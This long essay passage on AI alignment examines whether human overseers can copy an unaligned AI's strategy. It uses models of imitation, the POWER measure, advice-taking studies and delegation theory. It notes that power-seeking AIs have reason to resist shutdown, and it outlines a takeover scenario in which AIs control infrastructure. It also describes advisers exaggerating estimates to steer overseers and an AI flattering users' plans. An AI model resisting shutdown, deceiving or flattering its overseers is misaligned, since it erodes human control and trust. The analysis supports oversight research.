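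Firms are often in the human player's position. Economists use the term causal ambiguity when people can't tell which of a firm's practices cause its success. *Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) models firms that enter an industry one after another without knowing how efficient they will be. Lasting differences in profit appear even when no firm has market power or benefits from its size. To see why, suppose everyone can see that a factory earns 40, but trying to copy it costs 10. One attempt in five succeeds and also earns 40, and the others earn nothing. An attempt brings in 8 on average, which is less than it costs, so nobody tries and the original factory keeps earning 40.

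A strategy can be hard to copy even when all of it is public. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) showed this with a model in which a firm's decisions affect one another. *How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) explains a model of the same kind. A firm makes N yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to outsource production. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on that decision and K others. The firm's performance is the average of these contributions. If K is 0, the firm can get each decision right separately, but if K is N − 1, changing any decision changes every contribution.

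Suppose a leader has made the best possible choice on twelve decisions, each contributing 0.8, and an imitator copies all but one correctly. If K is 0, the wrong choice contributes 0.4 on average, and the imitator's performance is about 0.77. If K is 11, the mistake replaces all twelve contributions with new random numbers, and the imitator's performance is about 0.5, the same as if it had tossed a coin for every decision. An imitator that copies each decision correctly 95% of the time will get all twelve right 54% of the time, but will get a hundred right less than 1% of the time.

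Firms can't easily calculate a good strategy either. Rivkin proved that finding the best combination of decisions is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows out of reach as strategies get larger. Firms that improve one decision at a time soon get stuck where any single change makes things worse, even though some very different combination would be better. An AI can search much faster than a firm, but it faces the same limit. So does an unaligned AI, which may have found its own strategy partly by luck.

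Csaszar and Siggelkow found more encouraging results. They simulated five firms that improved one decision at a time and copied some of the best performer's decisions whenever they got stuck. When the firms faced the same conditions and their decisions were only loosely connected, copying more decisions helped in the short run, but copying more than eight of the twelve added little because firms could work out the rest. In the long run, copying one or two decisions each time was enough, because it moved a stuck firm to a position from which it could improve again. An AI that is good at improving its own plans might therefore need only fragments of a rival's strategy. But the long run in this simulation was a hundred rounds, and an AI developing a technology that takes ten years might get only five if each round means building and testing a prototype.

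*Revisiting the imitation assumption* (2018) uses the same kind of model to argue that imitation is riskier than people assume. Imitators become more likely to catch up with the leader, but also more likely to do far worse than if they had not imitated. The result depends on how much of the leader's practice they can see and what they focus on learning afterwards.

A leader can also choose a strategy that is hard to copy. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, compared strategies made of separate modules with strategies whose parts all affect one another. Modular strategies were easier to improve, but imitators soon caught up. IBM may have had this problem with its System/360 computers, whose modular design sped up improvements but also helped other companies sell compatible parts. The paper also found that allowing a few links between modules kept most of the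 benefit and preserved the leader's advantage. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, found that when a strategy is moderately complex, a firm that knows its own strategy better than its rivals do can repeat it in a new place more easily than they can copy it. An unaligned AI that ran many copies of itself would probably have that advantage.

Copying rivals is therefore a good policy for separate, visible resources that are for sale, but not for a research program that depends on a service network, a reputation and many small choices. These results don't bear on Christiano's hope that the AI can find an equally good strategy of its own, but that hope depends on whether an assisted overseer would recognize the strategy.

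### Rivals who move first or hide

A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a duel between two equally fast cowboys, one of whom realizes that shooting first wins but tries to copy that strategy too late. Another commenter replied that the strategy-stealing argument requires only that an equally good strategy was available to both sides from the beginning, not that anyone copy a move after seeing it.

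This is a fair defense of the argument, but it doesn't apply to an overseer who learns what a resource is worth by watching a rival acquire it, because that overseer always starts after the rival. On the earlier cost curve, starting a six-year project three years late doubles the cost of finishing on time. If only one harbor is deep enough for large ships, the second party can't get it at any price unless the owner sells.

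A small rival also has a good reason to hide, because people can't match a project they haven't noticed. Taylor's theorem assumes that the majority knows everyone else's policies, but a technology that takes five years to develop may produce nothing visible until it is nearly finished.

Rivals can also exploit a predictable imitator. If one player in rock-paper-scissors always repeats whatever won the last round, an opponent who has just won with paper can win again with scissors, and can keep winning this way forever. Similarly, an unaligned AI that knew others were copying its purchases could buy things it had no use for. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might deliberately choose a strategy that involves a great deal of suffering so that others won't be willing to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

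### Resources that help with almost any goal

Christiano argued that, in the worst case, the AI should do no worse than if it looked for a strategy useful for a variety of long-term goals. This fallback requires almost no knowledge of the overseer.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a formal measure of this kind of usefulness. They describe the world as a set of states that an agent can move between, and a goal as a reward for being in each state. They define a state's POWER as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

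POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the starting state, V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from that state on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards after the starting state. The fraction in front converts that total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. If it can stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there, it will choose the better of the two, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. If the agent can visit the second state but has to come back each time, its POWER is between 0.58 and 0.67, depending on γ.

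Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, keeping a range of options open is best for most goals. This supports Christiano's fallback because it shows that an AI can sometimes choose the right action without knowing what it will eventually want. For example, an AI might be able to reach nine final outcomes if it acquires a harbor, but only one other if it doesn't. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, acquiring the harbor is right for nine goals in ten.

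The measure depends heavily on which goals go into the average. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among n final states has a POWER of n/(n + 1), so the first option is worth 0.5 and the tenth adds only 0.009. If each state is instead worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, the first option is worth 1 and the tenth adds 0.91. An AI using the even distribution would place little value on a tenth technology, while one using the lopsided distribution would value it almost as much as the first. Someone has to choose the distribution, and an overseer who underrates rare, very large payoffs may choose the wrong one.

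The measure also assumes that the agent knows every state it could reach and how to get there. A calculation that leaves out underground batteries will give the disused mine shaft little POWER, for the same reason that its market price was low. Turner and colleagues expect later work to extend their theory from perfect planning to the behavior of trained systems. Until then, the formula defines what it means for a resource to be useful for many goals but doesn't help anyone discover an unfamiliar use.

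It also matters whose options the AI is trying to increase. An AI that is switched off has no options left, so one that wanted POWER for itself would usually have a reason to prevent shutdown. Christiano wants the AI to increase its overseer's options instead. But the POWER formula assumes that the holder uses every option perfectly, so it overstates the real choices of an overseer who owns a technology without understanding it.

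Keeping options open can also cost more. If a paperclip maximizer needs only one of two technologies that cost 10 each, an overseer who may need either has to spend 20 on both or buy one and risk needing the other. So the fallback works best for money, electricity and computing power, which obviously serve many purposes, but most overseers already value those. It helps much less with a slow, specialized technology.

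### Later versions of the assumption

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to act on. Some readers thought his list of exceptions showed it was too inaccurate for that. Wei Dai suggested that the assumption was a goal for researchers to work toward, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, treats strategy-stealing as a property of a single AI. An AI has it if it is equally good at pursuing all the different things people might want. If it doesn't, the values that are easiest to specify win out over the rest. Hubinger thinks this matters most for a corrigible AI that tries to do what people want but doesn't figure out for them what they want.

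The problem in this version can arise without an unaligned rival. Suppose an AI is excellent at making money, because it gets feedback every day, but mediocre at building a reputation, because feedback takes years. An overseer who asks it for flexible influence will probably end up with plenty of money and a weak reputation. The language models that earned high profits in the battery simulation while neglecting supercapacitors may have had a similar imbalance. Another researcher asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell an AI to hold back on the aims it understands until it has figured out the others. That might preserve the balance, but a competitor that didn't hold back would get ahead in the meantime.

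In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith concludes that the assumption "may well be false in important ways", even if researchers learn to align AI with any values they like. Some competitors may be willing to lie and steal, may have no fragile humans to protect, or may not mind if their values change over time. Agents who reflect less may also have an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. This last case is closest to the problem of slow overseers, because someone who spends three months asking whether a technology would cause suffering will start later than a rival who skips the question.

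Carlsmith distinguishes such disadvantages from races that leave everyone worse off. Two countries building up weapons may both prefer smaller arsenals, and so benefit from an agreement. An agreement is much harder to reach with a competitor that gains from the contest or, like the locusts, values expansion for its own sake. The usual remedy is to restrict the competition, for example by forbidding the creation of certain kinds of agents or limiting their growth. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such restriction, but finds the necessary control frightening because it could lead to stagnation or tyranny.

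### Stopping a rival instead of matching it

Christiano makes a similar point about the original example, in which humans control 99% of resources. A large coalition can stop a minority from doing something harmful rather than match it. It could also tax those who save everything for the distant future, to take back some of the advantage they gain by spending nothing today.

Stopping a project often takes less knowledge than copying it. A government that couldn't build a rival's technology might still refuse the permits or cut off the electricity. In Rivkin's model, a single wrong choice can ruin a copy of a tightly connected strategy, so blocking a single choice could also badly damage the original, at least until its owner adjusted the others. Long lead times also help. If people take three years to see the danger in a ten-year project, they are too late to finish their own version at the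 same time without paying more, but they still have seven years to stop the rival's.

The majority still has to see the danger. If almost everyone thinks a technology is useless, nobody will forbid it, so this answer also fails when the blind spot is shared. The majority also needs practical control of what it owns. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world in which AIs already run factories and data centers, write most of the code, do most of the trading and would fight any war. People might own 99% of everything on paper but have to rely on AIs to enforce a ban. If many of those AIs were unaligned, humans would no longer be the majority in practice.

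Even a successful ban protects humanity as a whole rather than a particular overseer. A company that was slow to recognize a technology has no authority to stop a competitor from finishing it, and if the competitor's project is harmless, governments have little reason to step in.

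## Advice that leaves the decision with the overseer

Suppose an AI values a harbor site at 100, its overseer values it at 20, and the seller wants 50. If the AI must act on a valuation no higher than the overseer's, it won't buy the site. But it can tell the overseer what it thinks the site is worth. If the overseer's valuation then rises above 50, the AI can buy the site without overriding the overseer. How often this works depends on how much advice changes people's valuations.

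### How far people move toward advice

Researchers measure this with a number called the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If the overseer raises their estimate from 20 to 44 after hearing the AI's figure of 100, the weight is 24/80, or 0.3, and the price of 50 still looks too high. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate would rise to 52 and the overseer would buy the site.

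*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their judgments 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

People often give advice too little weight. If two people's errors are independent and equally large, each should move halfway toward the other's estimate, and further if the other person is more accurate. If the AI's typical error is half the overseer's, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. That would cut the overseer's typical error by 55%, while a weight of 0.3 would cut it by only 28%. People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

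People don't seem to discount advice more when it comes from a machine. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople relied more on advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts about running a city, and they kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess even when two AI systems gave recommendations.

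In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave more weight to an AI that contradicted them if they thought it was accurate. The estimates imply that someone who thought the AI was right 90% of the time gave it about 0.10 more weight than someone who thought it was right 60% of the time. People who were more confident in their own view gave the AI less weight. Smith Corona's managers were very confident in their brand, so the overseers who most need correcting may change their minds the least.

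### Advice that shifts to suit the listener

An adviser that cares only about the final decision has a reason to exaggerate, and Liu and Sinchaisri derive what it should say. In the simplest case, the overseer consults nobody else. If the overseer starts with an estimate of 20 and gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.3, an AI that wants the overseer to end up at 100 should say 287, because 20 + 0.3 × (287 − 20) is about 100. Developers could accidentally train an AI to exaggerate if they reward it for the decisions its overseers make after hearing its advice. The overseer would decide better for a while, but would no longer know the AI's real estimate. Rewarding the AI for accurate forecasts avoids this, at least where the outcome arrives soon enough to score.

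An AI's advice can also drift toward what the listener already thinks. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some people discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another participant, and some with nobody. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did in 47%. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet average donations did not differ significantly among the three groups.

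An adviser arguably should adapt to the person asking how much to give away, because the answer depends on that person's values. But the value of a harbor site is a question of fact, and adapting to the overseer can distort the estimate. Suppose the overseer values the site at 20, and the AI lowers its estimate from 100 to 60 after hearing this. If the overseer then moves 30% of the way toward the AI's estimate, the final valuation is only 32. An overseer can guard against this by getting the AI's estimate before revealing their own.

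### Five forms of advice

Each form of advice suits a different mistake. The table's example is the ten-year technology that the overseer has never thought of building.

| Form of advice | What the overseer gets | Failure it could cure |
|---|---|---|
| A bare forecast | "This will be worth 100." | The overseer's estimate is wrong, but they trust the AI's. |
| A forecast with reasons | The same figure, with the argument for it | The overseer holds a false belief that an argument could correct. |
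| A list of considerations | Uses, costs and rivals to think about | The overseer has overlooked something. |
| Opposing arguments | One AI's case for the technology and another's case against | The overseer accepts or rejects the AI's view too readily. |
| Training | Practice at judging technologies | The overseer keeps making the same kind of mistake. |

These forms of advice also differ in how much they help the overseer persuade other people. An overseer who needs a board's money can repeat the AI's argument to the board, but a forecast without an argument will persuade only members who already trust the AI.

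### Forecasts with and without reasons

Giving a forecast without reasons makes sense if the AI has a long record on similar questions. Nobody can have such a record on ten-year technology forecasts, so the overseer will want reasons.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested how much explanations help people use an AI's advice on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI alone got 60% right. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, so they would have done better to copy them. Adding the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be correct didn't help (47%), and expert explanations helped somewhat (55.5%). With explanations written by a language model, people got 72.5% right, more than the AI alone. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and found the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong.

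This is good evidence that an AI's reasons can both persuade people and help them catch its mistakes. But people still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors, even though an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation. If an AI argues that a technology will be decisive because grid connections will be scarce in 2036, the overseer can't look that up.

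Outside research doesn't necessarily fix this. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Some also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer who spends three months studying a proposal may likewise become more certain but no more likely to be right.

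### Lists of things to consider

Nobody had thought of putting a battery in the disused mine shaft, so an AI could have helped just by mentioning the idea. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, a 2026 experiment in the journal Strategy Science, tested advice of roughly this kind. The 348 people whose results it reports had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched videos pitching two Kickstarter products, listed the pros and cons of each, and chose the one they expected to be more successful. The first product, a water filter bottle, had raised its money, shipped on time and gone on sale elsewhere, while the second, a charging and storage device for power sockets, had done none of these things.

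Some participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to offer weighted pros and cons based only on the videos. Some had three minutes for each product, including watching the video.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly, no time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Chose correctly, time limit | 54% | 65% |
| Categories considered, no time limit | 4.1 | 9.4 |
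| Categories considered, time limit | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Information overload, no time limit | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Information overload, time limit | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The chatbot changed how people saw the problem. Without a time limit, the share of their points that concerned matters other than customers and marketing, such as costs, funding and how easily rivals could copy the product, rose from 17% to 42%. But people who used the chatbot also went into less detail on each category, felt more overloaded and felt less ownership of their lists. They reported more time pressure even when they had no time limit. None of the differences in correct choices was statistically significant.

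However, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. Across the timed and untimed groups, 65% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 58% of those without it. With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 18. Everyone also judged the same two products, so the result depends heavily on one pair. The chatbot could use only what was in the videos, so it had less to add than an AI that knew more than its overseer. For example, it couldn't mention a rival product or a similar device that had failed.

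The overload is still a warning for any overseer who reviews many proposals. The chatbot helped people think of more things when they had plenty of time, but it added only about one category when they were rushed.

### Advice to business owners in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, tested AI advice on real business owners, who have to live with their choices, unlike participants in laboratory experiments. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners in 2023, according to their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions through WhatsApp, and the other half got a business training guide. The researchers then tracked the businesses' revenues and profits.

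On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better.

Both groups asked similar questions and received similar answers. The AI gave three to five suggestions per question, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* reports that the average owner ended up with nearly two dozen. Weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which reduced their margins or raised their costs. Stronger owners more often chose changes that suited their business. For example, a car wash began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

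This suggests that the bottleneck is choosing among ideas rather than having them. Suppose that four of an owner's 24 suggestions would each raise profits by 5% and the other 20 would each lower them by 1%. An owner who picks three at random breaks even on average, but one who picks three good ones gains 15% and one who picks three bad ones loses 3%. The same list can therefore help some owners and hurt others without changing average profits.

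The trial doesn't prove this, because the researchers randomized access to the adviser but not the choice of suggestions. Owners who were already doing well may have had more cash, better locations or more loyal customers, which let them carry out ideas that weaker owners couldn't. A struggling owner may also cut prices because they need money this week. Researchers could test this directly by giving some weaker owners a short list of suggestions chosen by someone with good judgment and seeing whether they caught up.

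If choosing is the bottleneck, an AI doesn't help its overseer much by listing thousands of combinations. It could rank them, but the overseer would then be relying on its forecasts again. It could also ask about the overseer's circumstances first, so that its suggestions are less generic. The trial used a 2023 model, and current ones may well give better advice. But an overseer who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones could still follow the bad ones that remained.

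### Assistants that people question and assistants that people obey

The design of an assistant may affect whether people use it to check their own thinking or to avoid thinking. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked 976 managers to plan a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone and then revised it. About a third revised without help, others could use an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, and the rest used a structured assistant that the researchers had built from the same model. One part of the structured assistant proposed theories of how a company might create value, another coached the manager, and a third selected which of the two should answer.

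Experts scored the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved AI. Plans improved by about 0.26 points more when people used the ordinary chatbot than when they worked alone. The structured assistant made no difference on average, yet its users raised their estimates of success the most.

The structured assistant's effects varied widely between users. It improved plans by 0.42 points among 184 managers with at least ten years' experience. Among 113 participants with doctorates, it raised estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points but did not significantly improve plans.

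The managers' messages suggest a reason. *Beyond Black Boxes* separates messages that hand over the whole task from those that ask the AI to evaluate or improve the manager's own work. Participants with doctorates handed over the task more often with the structured assistant than with the ordinary chatbot (34% versus 22%), and more of them asked only one question (64% versus 34%). Experienced managers asked for evaluation or improvement more often with the structured assistant (36% versus 26%). The same assistant led some people to delegate and others to seek feedback on their own work, so a designer would need to know who would use it.

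These subgroups are small, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so some of the differences may be chance. The paper describes the experienced managers as improving without inflated confidence, but its tables show that their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. That rise may have been justified, since their plans improved. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores reflect only experts' opinions of them, not actual earnings.

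After a single session, both assistants also made people more willing, by their own account, to rely on AI. This matters for human control because an overseer may start by asking for criticism and gradually come to accept whatever the AI proposes, without ever deciding to delegate. Designers could slow this shift by having the assistant ask for the overseer's plan first and comment on it instead of writing a new one. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, managers wrote a plan before they saw the AI, but many still let the AI revise it.

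### Opposing arguments

An overseer who is unsure whether to trust one AI could ask for arguments on both sides. In 2024, Csaszar and colleagues had GPT-4 criticize a business school's plan for using a billion-dollar gift. It produced 15 objections, and the researchers considered all of them reasonable. They pointed out that an AI isn't afraid to contradict a chief executive, which would have been useful at Smith Corona. But they didn't test whether the objections led to better decisions. An overseer probably also has to ask for criticism explicitly, because the AI in an experiment by Maier and colleagues never openly challenged a person's plan without being asked.

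In a more formal version, called debate, two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that true arguments are easier to defend than false ones. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate as the consultants improved. This is a good reason not to rely on one persuasive adviser that might be arguing for the wrong side.

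The comparison makes debate look better than it might be in practice. The researchers had the consultant argue for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always follows it is right only half the time. An ordinary AI adviser recommends the answer it considers best. If that answer is right 75% of the time, so is an overseer who follows it blindly, and debate is worth having only if it does better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the consultant choose its side, and both they and Recchia and colleagues found this arrangement hard to beat reliably.

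Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of two-sided advice on 192 people, who answered hard questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4. GPT-4 itself answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. This made them more accurate on questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

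Those two results are compatible. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the AI is wrong on 25 and right on 75. If reading both sides helps people correct five more of the AI's errors but leads them to reject five of its correct answers, the total number of correct answers doesn't change. An overseer might still prefer two-sided advice if following a bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one. But rejecting a good recommendation is usually the worse mistake with a decisive technology, because the payoffs are lopsided. A well-argued case against the technology could give a skeptical overseer an excuse to reject it. Polaroid's managers, for example, already had a good argument against selling a camera that used no film.

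Debate also needs a judge who can recognize the better argument. In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could score the judge. But when two AIs disagree about what a technology will be worth in ten years, the overseer may find both cases plausible and return to their original opinion.

### Training the overseer

All these forms of advice leave the overseer's own judgment unchanged, which can limit what a human and an AI achieve together. Recchia and colleagues summarize a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination beat both the human and the AI when the human was the better of the two. When the AI was better, the human usually made the result worse than the AI's alone, as the investor did with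 Gemini in Csaszar and colleagues' venture tournament. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that these partnerships need to help people learn.

Training in strategy may improve foresight. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes a 2023 study in which Heshmati and Csaszar had people evaluate startups. Participants focused on what customers would see and thought less about factors such as costs and competitors. After a strategy course, they considered a broader range of factors and predicted success better.

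The chatbot in the 348-person experiment broadened people's thinking in the same direction without clearly improving their choices. Perhaps people who have learned to come up with a consideration themselves also know how much it matters, while people who copy it from a chatbot don't. But the experiment doesn't support courses either, since the 31% of participants who had taken a strategy course neither considered more categories nor chose correctly more often. This is weak evidence against training, because participants reported their own education, the courses presumably varied, and some people may have taken them decades ago. Heshmati and Csaszar's study tests training more directly.

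An AI could do the teaching. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (2026), a review of research relevant to doctors, suggests shifting emphasis from AI that replaces people to AI that tutors them. It argues that this could make doctors readier to use AI advice and ease fears that they will lose their skills or trust machines too much. For slow resources, a tutor could describe past technologies using only what people knew at the time, ask the overseer to value each one, and then reveal what happened. The overseer would see in an afternoon outcomes that took decades. The tutor would have to include technologies that rightly failed, or the overseer would learn to approve everything.

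Training the overseer preserves human control better than the other forms of advice, because it makes them less dependent on the AI. But it is slow, and it gives the AI a different kind of influence. An AI tutor that chose its cases badly could bias every later decision, and the overseer would experience the bias as their own judgment.

### Advice about value that lies years away

Strategy courses have the most direct support for improving judgments of future value, since Heshmati and Csaszar measured how well people predicted which ventures would succeed. An ordinary chatbot can modestly improve experts' ratings of a business plan, but the Kenyan trial suggests that its advice raises profits only for owners who were already doing well. Lists of considerations help people notice what they overlooked but haven't been shown to improve predictions. The evidence for giving reasons and opposing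 arguments comes from questions with known answers.

No one has tested any of these forms of advice on resources that take many years to pay off. The Kenyan trial came closest to a real investment, but it ended within months. In his contribution to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, and that the way to do that "is not a CEO asking a large language model" for the firm's next move. Resources that pay off slowly are among the hardest to verify, so evidence about advice on them will probably arrive last.

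Advice may still help an overseer whom it only partly persuades. In the harbor example, the overseer's valuation rose from 20 to 44, which was too low to justify paying 50. But the overseer may have reached 44 by giving a 30% chance to the AI's figure of 100 and a 70% chance to their own figure of 20. If so, the right to buy the site for 50 next year, once its value is clearer, is worth 0.3 × (100 − 50), or 15. An overseer who refuses to buy the site today should therefore be willing to pay 5 for that right. Similarly, an overseer who doubts a technology that takes ten years to build could fund only the first year of work, provided that the year's results will help settle who is right.

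## Letting the AI decide within limits

Suppose an AI recommends spending 60 on a new technology when its overseer had planned to spend 20. The AI may know something the overseer doesn't, but it may also want more spending than the overseer would want with the same knowledge. The overseer has reason to use the AI's knowledge and discount its preference for spending, but can't tell from the number alone how much of the gap comes from each. Sometimes the overseer would do better to let the AI make part of the decision than to keep trying to improve its advice, and economists have used a simple model to work out when.

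### An adviser who always wants to spend more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes advice from someone who knows more than the decider but prefers a different choice. In the standard version, the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. The decider wants to spend exactly that amount, while the adviser wants the decider to spend b more. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they wanted. If the right amount is 0.5 and the decider spends 0.7, the decider loses 0.04.

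Suppose the AI advises, the overseer decides, and b = 0.1. If the overseer believed every figure, the AI would add 0.1 to the truth. An overseer who expected this would subtract 0.1, the AI would then add 0.2, and so on, so the overseer can't rely on any exact figure. But the AI can credibly say whether the right amount is above or below 0.3. The overseer then spends the midpoint of that range, 0.65 if the AI says above and 0.15 if it says below. If the right amount is exactly 0.3, the AI wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The AI prefers 0.15 when the right amount is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. The overseer loses 0.031 on average, compared with 0.083 for spending 0.5 without any advice.

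In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule behind this example, which is that each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the two ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 long, and a third wouldn't fit. With b = 0.3, the second range would have to be 1.2 longer than the first, but the whole scale is only 1 long, so a single message can't credibly convey anything. A longer exchange may convey a little.

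*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares advice with delegation, in which the adviser makes the decision. An AI that decides for itself always spends b too much, so the overseer loses b². The table also includes two arrangements from *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009). In one, a neutral mediator adds random noise to the AI's message, so the AI gains less by exaggerating. The other caps what the AI may spend.

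| Arrangement | Average loss, b = 0.1 | Average loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Overseer decides after one message | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Overseer decides after hearing from a mediator | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| AI decides freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| AI decides, up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.054 |

When b is small, the overseer does much better by delegating than by relying on advice. Advice gives the overseer only a rough statement and loses most of the detail that the AI knows. An AI that decides for itself uses all of the detail and overspends by a small, constant amount. Goltsman and colleagues show that conversation cannot bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3, regardless of how many rounds it takes or whether there is a mediator. At b = 0.01, that is 0.0033, while delegation loses only 0.0001. When b is above about 0.29, the constant overspending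 causes a larger loss than an uninformed guess, so the overseer should not let the AI decide freely. Dessein concludes more generally that a decider should delegate if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decider's uncertainty.

The cap does best in both columns. With b = 0.3, the AI may spend up to 0.7. It wants to spend 0.7 or more only when it knows that the right amount is between 0.4 and 1. An overseer who knew only that range would choose its average, which is also 0.7. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that letting the adviser choose freely within a single range is also best in more general cases, if the two sides' preferences are close enough.

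Dessein found that a decider who delegates but keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict between decider and adviser is extreme. An adviser who expects a veto has a reason to propose what the decider will accept, so the decider learns less. Adding another adviser can help more. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that advice can beat delegation when it passes through an intermediary with the opposite bias. An overseer might copy this by having a second AI, one inclined to reject spending, report on the first AI's requests.

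Delegation can also make sense when the AI has no bias, because people tend to underweight even honest advice. On average, people moved 37% of the way toward the figure given by a neutrally described adviser. An overseer who starts at 0.5 and moves that far toward a perfectly accurate figure loses 0.033, more than three times the loss from delegating to an AI with b = 0.1.

All these figures assume the AI knows the right amount exactly. For slow resources, nobody has shown that AI judges better than its overseers, and an AI that only guesses increases overspending without contributing useful knowledge.

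### When the overseer doesn't know the AI's aims

An overseer who can check the AI's claims may not need to delegate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's model, in which the adviser can say anything, with models in which the adviser can withhold information but not lie. In the second kind of model, an overseer who knows that the AI wants to spend more can assume that the right amount is the lowest one the AI's evidence allows. An AI that can prove 0.6 is right should then do so, because the overseer will otherwise spend less. Ideally, the overseer learns everything the AI knows and gives up no control. This depends on proof, which an AI can provide for the depth of a harbor or the terms of an electricity contract, but not for what a technology will earn in 2036.

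The model also assumes that the overseer knows b. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers this unrealistic for AI systems. Uncertainty about b raises the expected loss from free delegation even if the average bias is the same, because large biases cause disproportionately large losses. If b is 0.3, the overseer's expected loss is 0.09. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, it is 0.13. A cap of 0.64 would reduce that to 0.057, which is better than an uninformed guess.

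*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) proves that a sufficiently risk-averse decider should set the same cap for every adviser. A less risk-averse decider can gain by offering a choice between two sets of limits, one allowing any moderate amount and the other allowing more extreme amounts but nothing in between. The less biased advisers choose the extremes because they value the freedom to spend very little, so the decider learns something about their aims. This might not work for long with an AI that expected to earn more freedom later by looking unbiased.

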